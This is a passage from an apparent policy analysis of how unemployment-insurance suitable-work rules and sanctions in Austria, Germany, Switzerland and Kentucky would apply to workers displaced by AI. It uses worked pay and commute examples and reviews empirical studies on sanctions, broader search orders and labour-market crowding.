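Offer A is €100 short, so she can refuse it. The two special payments make no difference, because they raise both sides of the comparison by a sixth. She does not need her occupational protection, which has 40 days left. If the haulage firm raised its offer to €3,200, she would have to rely on that protection and show how a spell in dispatch would make a return to translation substantially harder.

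The protection ends after day 100 and the 80 per cent floor after day 120. On day 130 the floor is 75 per cent, or €3,000, and offer A pays €100 more. She can't refuse it because of the journey either. According to JUSLINE's *RS Vwgh 2024/9/3 Ra 2023/08/0079* (2024), the statutory two hours correspond to a quarter of a normal eight-hour working day. Her journey is a third longer than two hours, and the courts allow up to half longer. She must therefore accept offer A on day 130 and in month 8.

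Under the Act, as JUSLINE reproduces it, a new job can still be suitable even if the translator's old agency has promised to rehire her later. If she had already agreed to return, she could take the new job without owing the agency damages.

Offer B is €700 below the first floor and €500 below the second, so she can refuse it for as long as her insurance benefit lasts. The assistance tier has no such floor, and offer B would become suitable on her first day there.

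### Germany: ten minutes too far

Germany allows a pay cut of up to 20 per cent in the first three months, which also gives a floor of €3,200. Offer A pays too little on day 60. By day 130, in her fifth month, the permitted cut is 30 per cent and the floor is €2,800, so the offer pays enough. It still does in month 8, because her take-home pay would be well above her benefit.

The journey is ten minutes over the usual limit of two and a half hours, which gives her only a weak objection. The Bundesagentur für Arbeit expects claimants to use any means of transport available to them, so the objection fails if the 2 hours 40 minutes is the time by train and she owns a car that saves ten minutes. It also fails if comparable workers in her region usually travel that long.

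Even if the commute is too long to be required, from the fourth month she may have to take the job and move, since a single person with nobody to care for may struggle to show an important reason to stay. She therefore probably couldn't refuse the job because of distance alone, either on day 130 or in month 8.

In the first six months of unemployment, offer B pays too little to be suitable, since €2,500 is below both €3,200 and €2,800. From the seventh month, it is suitable if take-home pay, after work expenses, is at least as much as the benefit. A German nursing home would have to pay more than €2,500 for a 40-hour week because the sector has its own minimum wage, so in Germany offer B would have to be something like household help.

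The agency calculates this per day, counting each month as 30 days. It deducts a flat 20 per cent for social contributions, then income tax, and pays a childless claimant 60 per cent of what is left. Under its instructions, staff may use the same standardised method to work out the net wage on offer. The calculations below apply 2026 rates for a single person to both jobs and round the tax.

| Step | Old job, €4,000 | Offer B, €2,500 |
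|---|---:|---:|
| Gross pay per day (× 12 ÷ 365) | €131.51 | €82.19 |
| Flat deduction of 20% | −€26.30 | −€16.44 |
| Income tax, approximately | −€17.50 | −€6.30 |
| Net pay per day | €87.71 | €59.45 |
| Net pay per month (× 30) | €2,631 | €1,784 |
| Benefit per month (60% of net) | €1,579 | – |

Offer B would bring in about €205 a month more than her benefit, before expenses. With the expenses in the agency's worked example, €50 for fares and €9 for union dues, she would be left with €1,725, still more than her benefit, and would have to accept. If she could show expenses above €205, she could refuse. Someone driving 25 kilometres each way on 20 days a month would reach that figure at about 20 cents a kilometre, if the office accepted the full cost. A parent's benefit is 67 per cent of net pay, which would leave so little margin that the cost of a monthly travel pass could be enough to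 allow a refusal.

### Switzerland: a low wage with a top-up

Swiss law has no timetable for these tests, so the verdict on each offer is the same on all three dates. The wage floor is 70 per cent of insured earnings, the Swiss term for reference earnings. Only the proportions matter, so the case can stay in euros:

4,000 × 0.70 = €2,800

Offer A passes and offer B is €300 short. Allowances may narrow the gap, as care jobs often include them for evening and weekend work. Omnilex, a legal database, describes a case in which the comparison included a shift allowance, but the loss of pay was still too large at 33.8 per cent.

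But the floor has an exception that leaves the translator little protection against offer B. Under the wording in force since January 2026, given in Informationsstelle AHV/IV's *Revisionen ALV-Ausgabe 2025* (2026), a job paying less than the 70 per cent floor can be suitable if the claimant receives compensation payments, which are available when the wage is lower than her unemployment benefit. Offer B pays less than the full benefit of 80 per cent of insured earnings (€3,200 here) and less than the 70 per cent (€2,800) that many childless claimants receive.

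The insurance would then pay her €1,050 or €1,200 a month, which is 70 or 80 per cent of the €1,500 she loses, and bring her total income to €3,550 or €3,700 before deductions. She would be better off than on benefit alone, so she could not refuse offer B because of its pay while the payments lasted. An employer cannot use these payments to pay less than the going rate at the fund's expense, because under a ruling quoted by Omnilex, the loss is calculated from at least the customary local wage for the work.

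In exceptional cases, a cantonal office can approve a job below the floor even without compensation payments. The office needs the consent of a tripartite commission of employers, unions and the authorities.

Her journey of 80 minutes each way would not make offer A unsuitable. A journey is too long only if it takes more than two hours each way and there is no suitable accommodation in the employer's area.

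That leaves the two occupational grounds in Swiss law, and at 45 she can use both. One requires a job to take reasonable account of her abilities and previous work, and the other protects her return to translation as long as she has a prospect of returning.

Her argument is stronger against the care job, which would use almost nothing she knows, than against the dispatch job, where she might use her languages every day because the haulier operates across borders. But SECO's *Arbeitslosigkeit* (2026), a guide for claimants from the State Secretariat for Economic Affairs, tells them to look outside their occupation if necessary, and it sets no threshold for "reasonable account". A cantonal court cited by Omnilex read the reference to abilities as partly about whether the claimant can do the job properly, and she could probably learn either one, so both results are open to argument.

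### Kentucky: seventeen weeks

To test the offers in Kentucky, assume that €1 is worth $1.15, that she earned the same pay throughout the year on which the state bases her benefit, and that she drives to work at an average of 45 miles an hour. Her old pay becomes $55,200 a year. The Kentucky Office of Unemployment Insurance's *Claimant Guide* (2026) sets the weekly benefit at 1.1923 per cent of pay over that year, up to $746. A job must pay 120 per cent of the benefit to meet the state's rule for offers that claimants must accept:

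- Weekly benefit: 55,200 × 0.011923 = $658
- Wage floor: 658 × 1.2 = $790
- Offer A: 3,100 × 1.15 × 12 ÷ 52 = $823 a week
- Offer B: 2,500 × 1.15 × 12 ÷ 52 = $663 a week

The floor is 74.4 per cent of her old pay, almost the same as Austria's later floor. The percentage would be the same at any exchange rate up to about $1.30, where her benefit would reach the maximum. The floor is much higher than the average replacement rate in the United States would suggest, because Kentucky's formula replaces 62 per cent of a steady wage below the cap. A data-entry clerk there who had earned $600 a week all year would have a floor of about $446, compared with $288 if her benefit replaced only 40 per cent of her pay.

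The rule applies once she has received six weeks of benefit, and it covers day 60 by only about a day. The state does not pay for the first week of a claim and then pays every two weeks, so her sixth and seventh weeks of benefit arrive together at about day 59.

Offer A pays enough, but its 80-minute drive is 60 miles at 45 miles an hour, twice the 30-mile limit. Offer B is about 22 miles away but pays $127 a week too little. Each offer fails one condition, so neither is automatically suitable. If the haulage firm let her do the dispatch work from home permanently, offer A would meet every condition and she would have to take it.

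A job that fails the rule may still be suitable under the general factors in the Kentucky Legislature's *341.100 Suitable work* (2023), which include the job's distance and her prospects of finding translation work locally. After two months, with some translation jobs still open, she could probably refuse both offers.

By day 130 her benefit has normally ended, so there is no suitable-work test to apply. One unpaid week and 16 paid weeks end on day 119. Her benefit would last until day 130 only if it ran for 18 weeks, which requires a state unemployment rate above 7 per cent when she claims, or if she were in approved training, during which she would not have to look for work. Even the longest benefit, 24 weeks, ends before month 8. After that she can refuse any job without penalty, but she receives no benefit. The Kentucky Center for Economic Policy reports that the share of claimants who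 use up their benefits is close to its 2013 peak even though layoffs are low, and attributes this to the state's cut in the number of weeks.

### If no translation vacancies were left

If no agency hired translators any more, the Austrian and German verdicts would stay the same, because they all depend on pay and distance. The Austrian dispute over whether an occupation that no longer exists keeps its protection would matter only if offer A paid at least €3,200 and came within the first 100 days.

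The Swiss translator could no longer base a refusal on returning to her occupation, only on her abilities and previous activity. In Kentucky, her prospects in translation would now count against her on day 60. She might still win a dispute over offer A because of the distance, but offer B would be a close case.

The loss of vacancies could matter even more if Kentucky were paying extended benefits, which become available when unemployment is high. For claimants on extended benefits, the statute, as FindLaw reproduces it, treats any work within their capabilities as suitable if it pays more than their weekly benefit plus any supplementary unemployment pay. Offer B would pay $5 a week more than that, so it would pass. Claimants with good prospects in their customary occupation are exempt from this stricter test, but a translator with no vacancies to apply for would not be.

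A fall in her pay before she lost her job would change more of these suitability decisions than the end of all translation work would. If AI had already reduced her pay to €3,300 throughout the period used to calculate her benefit, offer B would clear the Austrian floor from day 121 (€2,475) and the German floor from the fourth month (€2,310). It would clear the Swiss floor without any top-up. In Kentucky, the floor would be about €2,455 a month, so offer B would be automatically suitable on day 60. In Austria, she might avoid the lower floor if an earlier claim had preserved a higher assessment base.

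The table uses the original case again, in which past pay was €4,000 and a few translation vacancies remain. The last column shows what changes if those vacancies disappear.

| Country and offer | Day 60 | Day 130 | Month 8 | Deciding rule | No translation vacancies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, A | May refuse | Must accept | Must accept | Wage floor of 80%, then 75% | No change |
| Austria, B | May refuse | May refuse | May refuse | Wage floor | No change |
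| Germany, A | May refuse | May refuse the commute, but may have to move | May refuse the commute, but may have to move | Pay and distance, then the duty to move | No change |
| Germany, B | May refuse | May refuse | Must accept if expenses are no more than about €205 a month | Pay cut limit, then net pay against benefit | No change |
| Switzerland, A | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable | Abilities, previous activity and return to occupation | Weaker case for refusing |
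| Switzerland, B | Arguable, with a stronger case for refusing | Same | Same | Same grounds, because the top-up lifts the wage floor | Weaker case for refusing |
| Kentucky, A | Probably may refuse | No benefit left | No benefit left | 30-mile limit, then general factors | Weaker case for refusing |
| Kentucky, B | Probably may refuse | No benefit left | No benefit left | 120% wage floor, then general factors | Close case on day 60 |

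## Penalties for refusing a job, and what pressure does to later work

The Austrian translator has to accept the dispatch job on day 130. If she turns it down because she still hopes that a translation agency will hire her, she faces an investigation and probably a sanction. If the threat of a sanction persuades her to take the job instead, her pay and security may be affected for years.

### From the refusal to the appeal

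When the haulage firm reports the refusal, AMS stops the translator's benefit at once, before deciding whether she did anything wrong. It then invites her to an interview. If she doesn't attend, staff continue investigating and invite her again, with a summary of their findings and a warning about the penalty. If she misses that appointment too, they can decide without hearing her.

At the interview, staff use a form that covers six kinds of objection: pay, the type of work, hours, health and morality, travel time, and care duties. She can add other reasons, and staff also note the points she does not object to. They have to write down what she says even if they think it is wrong, and they decide only after the investigation ends. If her real worry is that AI will soon take over dispatch work too, staff can record it under "other reasons", but no Austrian suitability test covers how long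 a job is likely to last.

Staff can phone the employer to check undisputed facts. If the claimant's and employer's accounts conflict, staff have to question the employer formally as a witness. Such conflicts can arise because a claimant whose behaviour leads an employer not to hire her can receive the same sanction as one who refuses the job. One of AMS's examples is an applicant for a service job who asked for €10,000 a month at the interview.

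The translator can appeal against the decision. AMS then has to check the job against every suitability test that might help her, including ones she did not mention at the interview, before the case goes to court. She can also find other work while the penalty runs. Four weeks in a different job cancel the whole penalty, as four weeks of self-employment can, and a shorter job reduces it by the number of days worked. A translator who refuses the dispatch job and finds a translation post three weeks later therefore has no penalty if she stays in the post for four weeks.

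In Germany, the office must hear the claimant before it decides, and it gives her account and the employer's equal weight. According to the Bundesagentur für Arbeit's instructions of July 2026, doubts count in her favour unless the law requires her to prove the point. The office may keep paying her provisionally if a sanction is unlikely. It can impose a sanction only if it gave her a full warning in advance, specific to that offer, of how long the sanction would last. It therefore cannot impose a six-week sanction if it warned her of a three-week one.

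### How long the sanction lasts

| Country | First refusal | Second refusal | Further refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 6 weeks | 8 weeks | 8 weeks each |
| Germany | 3 weeks | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Norway | 8 weeks | 6 months, if within 12 months | 6 months, if within 12 months |

In Austria, the penalty returns to six weeks only after the claimant has earned a new entitlement. The OECD puts Austria's penalty for repeated refusals at more than 14 weeks, but the figure in the AMS instructions is eight weeks. The OECD may be counting a separate rule, mentioned in the instructions, that lets AMS stop benefit altogether after several sanctions.

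Germany's first sanction is milder, but repeated sanctions can end the whole claim. Once a claimant's sanctions add up to 21 weeks, she loses her remaining benefit, provided that the office notified her of each sanction in writing and warned her that the claim could end. Three refusals are enough, because they bring sanctions of 3, 6 and 12 weeks. Sanctions for other reasons also count, including the usual 12 weeks for resigning without good cause. Someone who resigns because she expects AI to take her job, and then refuses two suitable offers, could therefore also reach 21 weeks.

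Even a first German sanction is large compared with what a low-paid job adds to a claimant's income. In month 8, the German translator's benefit is €1,579 a month, and the household job would leave her €146 a month better off after fares and union dues. Refusing it would cost her three weeks' benefit, about €1,105, or more than seven months of that gain. The office also deducts the three weeks from the length of her claim, so she can't collect the money later.

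### How often offices impose sanctions

According to the OECD, the number of sanctions in Austria in 2024 for refusing or obstructing a job or training equalled 8 per cent of the number of jobseekers. The German figure for 2023, which also covers people who dropped out of training, was 3 per cent. In Norway, about 3 per cent of benefit recipients received a sanction for breaking any of the rules for jobseekers between 2014 and 2019.

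The OECD warns that such figures are not fully comparable, because countries' laws and definitions differ. The Austrian ratio counts sanctions, so a person sanctioned twice is counted twice. The Norwegian ratio covers every kind of breach. When the Austrian ratio also includes every kind of breach, it is 38 per cent for 2024, based on 162,435 sanctions and 426,012 jobseekers supported by unemployment insurance.

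The ranking is different in older figures. Van den Berg and Vikström (2009), in *Monitoring job offer decisions, punishments, exit to work, and job quality*, cite a 2003 comparison in which Switzerland had about 40 sanctions for every 100 unemployed people, Norway about 11, Germany about one and Sweden fewer than one. They say Sweden's number was low partly because only the caseworker who helps a claimant look for work can report her. Before 2001, sanctioned claimants in Sweden lost all benefit for 60 days, which many caseworkers thought too harsh to use.

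Sanction rates also depend on how many offers people receive. If AI reduces the number of vacancies, claimants will have fewer jobs to refuse, and the sanction rate could fall even if offices become no more lenient.

### What sanctions do to the next job

People who receive sanctions may differ from other claimants in ways that also affect their later jobs, such as motivation. Researchers try to separate the effect of a sanction from these differences by using its timing. A claimant can't predict exactly when the office will penalise her, so if her chance of starting work jumps just after a sanction, the sanction probably caused the jump. Researchers also allow for hidden traits that could make someone both more likely to be sanctioned and slower to find work. The method is less reliable than a randomised trial because it depends on how well the statistical model describes those traits.

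Van den Berg and Vikström studied records covering the whole Swedish population from 1999 to 2004. Swedish caseworkers at the time concentrated on whether claimants refused suitable offers, while most other countries checked how hard people searched. A sanction raised the rate at which claimants started work by 23 per cent, but their hourly pay in the new job was 3.8 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been. For a bookkeeper who used to earn 2,400 a month, a pay cut of that size would be about 90 a month.

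The sanctioned workers were also about 10 percentage points more likely to work part-time, and they moved more often into occupations that require less education. These effects lasted, with a pay gap of 4.7 per cent three to four years after people left unemployment, although by then the researchers could observe wages for only a minority of them.

In 2001, Sweden cut the penalty for a first refusal to a quarter of the benefit for 40 days. The milder sanctions moved people into work faster than the old ones. This may be because caseworkers began to report less serious breaches, and the people who committed them reacted more strongly to being penalized. The result suggests that a penalty can be effective without taking away a claimant's whole income.

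Van den Berg and Vikström use a simple model to explain what a sanction for refusing offers can achieve. Offers reach a claimant at the rate λ. She rejects the share F(φ) that pay less than φ, the lowest wage she will accept, so she starts work at this rate:

λ × (1 − F(φ))

The model assumes that she accepts every offer after a sanction, so the rate at which she starts work rises to λ. The sanction therefore multiplies her chance of starting work by 1 ÷ (1 − F(φ)). If the model were exactly right, the 23 per cent increase in Sweden would mean that claimants had been turning down about 19 per cent of their offers.

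Pressure cannot raise the rate at which people take jobs above λ, the rate at which they receive offers, which matters if AI reduces the number of offers. Suppose the translator receives an offer every five months on average and rejects 19 per cent of them. A sanction that makes her accept every offer raises the rate at which she takes jobs from 0.16 to 0.20 a month. If she receives an offer only every 20 months, the same sanction raises it from 0.04 to 0.05.

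In the model, strict checks on refusals could also backfire, because a claimant can avoid sanctions by searching less, so that she receives no offers to refuse. Van den Berg and Vikström think this is most likely among people with generous benefits but outdated skills, because most jobs open to them pay less than the benefit. A well-paid programmer displaced by AI could end up in that position. The researchers found no sign that the threat of a sanction had much effect on Swedes who had not yet been sanctioned.

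*How Effective are Unemployment Benefit Sanctions?* (Arni, Lalive and van Ours, 2009) examines the threat of a penalty separately from the penalty itself, using 23,961 Swiss spells of unemployment that began in 1998 and 1999 among people aged 30 to 55. Swiss offices had to send a written warning before they cut someone's benefit, and the claimant had about two weeks to respond. In this sample, about 20 per cent received a warning and 8 per cent lost benefit.

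A warning raised the rate at which people found jobs by 17 per cent, and a sanction raised it by a further 16 per cent. But both also moved some people off benefits without getting them into work. A warning raised the rate at which people left the labour force by 89 per cent, and a sanction added another 67 per cent. Only about one spell in eight ended with the person leaving the labour force, and many of these people later came back.

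Sanctioned people left the first job they took at a rate 15 per cent higher than they would have without the sanction. Arni and colleagues estimate that a sanction cost the average worker 30 days' full pay over the two years after leaving unemployment. Appeals offered little protection, because a court took at least a year to decide and the office could stop the benefit in the meantime.

Workers bear these losses, but a government may still think sanctions worthwhile because the insurance fund pays benefits for a shorter time. The results weaken the claim that pressure serves the claimant's own interest. Shorter unemployment helps her only if the job she takes sooner is not much worse than the one she would have found later.

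### Advice and orders to search more broadly

An office can also pressure claimants before they refuse a job, by telling them to apply for other kinds of work. Dutch law does this after six months, when every job becomes suitable. Van der Klaauw and Vethaak (2023), in *Empirical Evaluation of Broader Job Search Requirements for Unemployed Workers*, studied a trial with about 132,000 people under 50 who reached that point between 2015 and 2017. The office was to invite 90 per cent of them, chosen by the last digit of their social security number, to a meeting about broader search.

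Claimants brought their CV, their past applications, the employers' replies and two suitable vacancies to the meeting. If the caseworker thought someone was searching too narrowly, she could set a compulsory task. The task often began with applying for two vacancies in other sectors, further away or at lower pay.

In the first 18 months of their claims, people who attended the meeting because of the invitation spent 1.4 weeks less on benefits and received €879 less. The programme cost about €169 for each person invited. Attendees' earnings rose by less than half as much as their benefits fell, and that rise could have been due to chance, so the fund probably gained more than they did.

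The compulsory task had the opposite effect. It lengthened claimants' time on benefit by 2.3 weeks over the following year and cost the fund €838 per person. Van der Klaauw and Vethaak estimated this by comparing similar claimants who had strict or lenient caseworkers. Offices in effect assigned claimants to caseworkers at random, and some caseworkers set the task in fewer than half of their meetings while others set it in more than 90 per cent.

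The task also seems to have led to worse jobs. Two years later, it had reduced the weekly hours of those in work by 6 per cent and their chance of a permanent contract by 8 percentage points. They were no more likely to work in a new sector. Van der Klaauw and Vethaak conclude that the task took time away from applications that had a better chance of success, much as promoting distant jobs did in Germany.

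They contrast their findings with those of a study by Belot and colleagues, who showed jobseekers a wider range of vacancies but left them free to ignore the suggestions. People who had been searching narrowly then got more interviews. Unlike an order, a suggestion can correct a mistaken view of the market without binding people who had good reasons to search as they did.

If a bookkeeper's occupation is declining slowly, the Dutch results are a reason to let her concentrate on bookkeeping and related jobs for longer than six months, as long as she is getting interviews. They are much less informative about an occupation that has collapsed. Specialists benefit from searching narrowly because employers in their own field value them more than others would. If AI has left no employers in that field, specialists lose this advantage, and requiring them to look elsewhere doesn't take time away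 from better applications.

These people are hard to tell apart. Van der Klaauw and Vethaak's estimates suggest, though not very precisely, that caseworkers most often assigned the task to the people it harmed most. An office that wants to send displaced workers into new fields would therefore need evidence about vacancies that is better than a caseworker's impression that someone is searching too narrowly.

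### Waiting or switching when an occupation declines

If pressure can push people into worse jobs, giving them more time to search might help them find better ones. Nekoei and Weber (2017) tested this in *Does Extending Unemployment Benefits Improve Job Quality?*, using an Austrian age rule. People with a long enough work record get 39 weeks of benefit if they claim at 40 or older, and 30 weeks if they claim younger. Nekoei and Weber compared people just above and just below that age. The extra nine weeks raised pay in the next job by about 0.5 per cent on average.

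For the bookkeeper, that would be only 12 a month. The average includes many people who found work long before week 30 and probably gave little thought to the extension, so the effect on those who needed the time may have been larger. Nekoei and Weber describe two opposing effects. Longer benefits let people aim for better-paid jobs, but a longer spell out of work lowers the pay they can get. If AI has removed most of the good jobs in an occupation, extra waiting time mostly has the second effect.

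Their study and the research on sanctions cover unemployed people in general, most of whom still had an occupation to return to. Other researchers have followed workers whose occupations changed or shrank.

*Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss* (Braxton and Taska, 2023) uses the skills listed in American online job advertisements to measure how much technology had changed each occupation. It attributes 45 per cent of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. New jobs in the old occupation required skills that the displaced workers lacked, so they moved to occupations where they could still use their existing skills but earned less. Waiting would have helped them only if they had learned the new skills in the meantime. A bookkeeper who can't yet supervise AI may likewise be unable to get a bookkeeping job even when there are plenty of vacancies.

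Edin, Evans and colleagues (2023) found smaller losses in *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, which compared Swedish workers whose occupations later declined with similar workers in other occupations. Between 1986 and 2013, the first group earned at most 2 to 5 per cent less in total. The lowest earners within each declining occupation lost more, up to 8 to 11 per cent. These averages include people who never lost their jobs, and the occupations shrank over many years. The results suggest that a slow decline gives most workers time to adapt, often while they are still employed, but they do not show that workers gain by waiting on benefit.

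Automation was more abrupt for American telephone operators, as Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) describe in *Answering the Call of Automation*. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T replaced operators with mechanical switching in more than half of its network, city by city. Young women who entered the labour market afterwards were as likely to have a job as before, because clerical and service work was growing. But ten years later, the women who had been operators when their city's exchange changed over were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work.

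None of these studies compares people who switched early with similar people who waited, so they don't show which was better. I would read them cautiously even for a single occupation, but the pattern is fairly consistent.

 

Waiting for a job in the old occupation probably makes sense while employers are still hiring for it and the worker has the skills they now want. Once those vacancies are gone, moving early is likely to be better, provided the new job uses some of what she knows. Forcing her into any available job risks the lasting pay losses that sanctions caused in Sweden.

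Results from ordinary unemployment apply best when an occupation declines slowly, because a better offer may still arrive. If the occupation collapses, pressure to take other work should do less harm and less good. A sanctioned bookkeeper who takes warehouse work gives up little if no bookkeeping job was going to appear, but the sanction also can't create job offers. The historical cases may also make the next job look easier to find than it will be. Women who would once have become operators could turn to clerical work because it was expanding, but McKinsey now expects employment in office support to fall.

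### When software finds the vacancies and writes the applications

Most of this research dates from when caseworkers picked vacancies by hand and claimants wrote their own applications. Software can now do both. According to the OECD, Canada's Job Bank has matched jobseekers with vacancies since 2018, and AMS has an AI-based information service on occupations, training and pay.

Automated matching lets an office send a claimant far more vacancies than a caseworker could choose. Suppose a German office's system sends the bookkeeper a dozen in one morning and she declines them all. Under the Bundesagentur für Arbeit's instructions, each refusal can lead to a sanction, but staff must consider how many proposals she received and how well they suited her. Sanctions for refusals on the same day run at the same time. The office can impose a longer sanction only if it has already notified her of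 an earlier one, so a single batch of proposals can't raise her sanction from three weeks to twelve.

In van den Berg and Vikström's model, a claimant who accepts an offer gets the job. A vacancy from a matching system only lets her apply, and her chance of being hired shrinks if other applicants use AI to apply for hundreds of jobs each. With 200 equally good applicants, it is 1 in 200. Yet an Austrian claimant who ignores a vacancy from AMS can lose six weeks' benefit, just as she can for refusing a job offer.

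The conditions for a sanction are stricter when a claimant refuses a job that AMS did not send her. AMS can usually sanction her only if the employer contacted her directly and offered at least an interview. An automated invitation from recruitment software might meet that condition even if nobody at the firm had read her application.

Machine-written applications also make search effort harder to judge. In one of AMS's examples, a man agrees to make five applications a week, and the Dutch rules required at least one. When each application took an hour or two, the number gave a rough idea of how hard someone was trying. A language model can write five in a few minutes. If offices raised the target in response, employers would receive even more applications and would be less likely to read each one carefully.

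Counting applications was a poor test even before this. Van der Klaauw and Vethaak note that jobseekers often recorded exactly one application a week, the legal minimum. *Motivating Job Seekers*, from ROA, a research centre at Maastricht University, describes an experiment with more than 200,000 Swedish jobseekers. Automated emails made them more likely to comply with reporting requirements but did not help them find jobs. Supportive messages reduced the number of applications and slightly lowered employment.

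Monitoring can also change how people search. *Counselling and Monitoring of Unemployed Workers*, an older randomised trial by van den Berg and van der Klaauw, found that counselling and monitoring did not affect how fast people found work, but that monitoring moved them from informal to formal search methods. That shift could do more harm now that AI can write application letters, because a polished letter no longer shows an employer that the bookkeeper can write one herself, whereas a former colleague's recommendation still gives useful information about her.

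Applications that software sends without supervision could also lead to sanctions. If a bookkeeper's software entered twice the advertised salary as her pay requirement, the employer might reject her and report it to the employment office. In Austria, staff would have to establish whether her behaviour was the reason she didn't get the job. In Germany, she might have to prove the mistake herself, because claimants bear the burden of proof for facts within their control.

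These problems weaken van den Berg and Vikström's case for checking how hard people search instead of punishing refusals. They argued that a harder search can turn up good jobs as well as bad ones. But checking works only if the office can distinguish a real search from a list of automated applications. If it can't, it may go back to punishing refusals, with the effects on pay seen in Sweden. The Dutch meetings were a better check than counting applications, because the caseworker saw the employers' replies and could ask the claimant why she had chosen each job.

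## When many people are displaced at once

If AI displaced thousands of people in one region within a few months, the number of vacancies would limit how many of them could return to work, whatever the law counted as suitable. An employment office can tell every claimant to send more applications, but it cannot penalise a claimant for refusing a job if none is available.

### Ten thousand bookkeepers and four thousand jobs

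Suppose 10,000 bookkeepers in one region lose their jobs in the same month. Each earned 2,400 a month and now receives a monthly benefit of 1,200. Over the next six months, local employers advertise 4,000 jobs that the bookkeepers could do. Under a protective rule, a job is suitable only if it is in bookkeeping or related work and pays at least 80 per cent of past pay (1,920). Under a loose rule, any job that pays more than the benefit is suitable.

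| Vacancies over six months | Monthly pay | Number | Suitable under the protective rule | Suitable under the loose rule |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bookkeeping | 2,400 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Payroll and related office work | 2,000 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Warehouse, shop and care work | 1,600 | 2,500 | 0 | 2,500 |
| Total | | 4,000 | 1,500 | 4,000 |

There are 15 suitable jobs for every 100 bookkeepers under the protective rule and 40 under the loose one. Even if the bookkeepers got every job in the table, 6,000 of them would still be out of work after six months.

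The bookkeepers would not get all the warehouse, shop and care jobs, because other people want them too. Suppose there are 8,500 of these other jobseekers. Under the protective rule, the bookkeepers fill the 1,500 office jobs and do not apply for the others. Employers fill 2,300 of the 2,500 remaining posts from the other jobseekers, and 200 stay empty. Under the loose rule, the 8,500 bookkeepers who are still unemployed also apply, and employers fill 2,400 of the 2,500 posts, hiring equally from the two groups.

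| People hired over six months | Protective rule | Loose rule |
|---|---:|---:|
| Displaced bookkeepers | 1,500 | 2,700 |
| Other jobseekers | 2,300 | 1,200 |
| Total | 3,800 | 3,900 |

The loose rule puts 1,200 more bookkeepers into work, but 1,100 other people miss out on jobs, so total employment rises by only 100. The rule would look much better in the insurance fund's accounts, because the fund saves 1,200 a month on each of the 1,200 bookkeepers, or 1.44 million a month in all. If the people who missed out were school leavers with no right to benefit, their losses would not appear in those accounts.

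The result depends on how many other jobseekers there are. If only 1,000 others wanted the 2,500 posts, the protective rule would leave 1,500 posts empty, and bookkeepers could fill them without displacing anyone. Schäfer's objection to pushing skilled people into less skilled work also depends on the number of other jobseekers.

### Evidence on crowding

The example's most doubtful assumption is that the number of vacancies stays fixed. More applicants make it easier and cheaper to fill a post, so employers may eventually create more jobs. Research on competition among jobseekers suggests that this response is too slow or too small to prevent crowding, at least at first.

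Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, tested a programme that helped young, educated jobseekers in France find work. They randomly chose what share of eligible people in each of 235 local labour markets to assign to the programme (none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all), and then randomly chose which people. They could then compare people outside the programme in markets where many of their rivals were in it with similar people in markets where nobody was. An ordinary trial lacks this comparison, so it counts a job won at a rival's expense as a gain.

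After eight months, people assigned to the programme were significantly more likely to have found a stable job. But Crépon and colleagues found that this advantage did not last and came partly at the expense of eligible people outside the programme. Overall, they estimated very little net benefit. The losses to people outside the programme were greatest in weak labour markets and where educated jobseekers competed mainly with each other. A region with many displaced office workers could meet both conditions.

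Rafael Lalive, Camille Landais and Josef Zweimüller studied the opposite situation in *Market Externalities of Large Unemployment Insurance Extension Programs* (2015). Between 1988 and 1993, Austria let older workers in some regions draw benefits for up to 209 weeks. While the scheme ran, jobseekers in those regions who did not qualify for the longer benefit found work faster, probably because they had less competition.

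Neither study tested a suitable-work rule. The French programme gave people help finding work and the Austrian one gave them more time on benefits, so the effect of a duty to accept work can only be inferred from them. Both studies support the example's general point that when one group searches harder, some of the jobs it gains would otherwise have gone to other people, but they don't support its specific numbers.

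### The American rule for high unemployment

Kentucky's stricter test for people on extended benefits follows a federal rule that applies in every state (20 CFR part 615, reproduced on the website CustomsMobile). Under the Extended Benefits programme, a state with high unemployment pays additional weeks of benefits to people who have exhausted their ordinary benefit.

Section 615.8 requires the state to classify each claimant's prospects of finding work in her customary occupation "within a reasonably short period" as good or not good. State law sets the length of the period. If her prospects are good, the ordinary suitability test still applies. If they are not good, any work within her physical and mental capabilities is suitable, unless one of these exceptions applies:

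- the job's gross weekly pay is no more than her weekly benefit plus any supplementary unemployment pay from her old employer;
- it pays less than the federal, state or local minimum wage, whichever is highest;
- the employer has not made the offer in writing or listed the job with the state employment service;
- state law would not penalise her for refusing it, for example because it is unreasonably far away or endangers her health.

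The protection against jobs with terms below local standards also still applies. Washington State's version of the rule, *WAC 192-240-020*, excludes jobs whose conditions are substantially less favourable than those of similar work in the area.

A worker whose occupation AI has ended would almost certainly have prospects classified as "not good", and states may classify many people in declining occupations the same way. California EDD's *Miscellaneous MI 60* includes standard wording for telling a claimant that her prospects are not good because she has no definite date to return to her customary occupation during her extended claim. Illinois General Assembly's *Section 2865.215* treats prospects as good if the claimant has a definite date to return to a former employer or a genuine job offer that starts within four weeks.

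These standards suit a factory worker whose plant will reopen in a month. A bookkeeper who has had three interviews but no offer would fail California's standard, even if bookkeeping were declining slowly and she had a fair chance of a job. She could argue that the federal regulation bases the test on her prospects and does not require a date. If the state penalises her for refusing a job, it must give her a written decision that she can appeal and that includes a finding on her prospects when the issue arose.

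The change in the pay test would be largest for well-paid workers. The programmer in the earlier pay example used to earn $2,500 a week and receives a benefit of $626. A warehouse job at $680 was below Kentucky's ordinary floor of $751, so it was not automatically suitable. She would have to take it if she were on Extended Benefits and had poor prospects in programming. If her old employer paid her another $100 a week in supplementary unemployment pay, a job would have to pay more than $726 to be suitable, so she could refuse the warehouse job. A company that cuts jobs because of AI could therefore use such payments to let its former employees keep some of their right to refuse lower-paid work.

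A claimant who refuses suitable work loses her extended benefits until she has worked in at least four weeks and earned at least four times her weekly benefit, which is $2,504 for the programmer. In a region with few vacancies, she might not be able to meet that condition before the extra weeks run out. If the state penalised her for refusing suitable work early in her ordinary claim, she must have worked since then to qualify for extended benefits, even if that penalty has ended. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Attachment to UIPL 14-81* recommended that states require at least four weeks of work in this case too.

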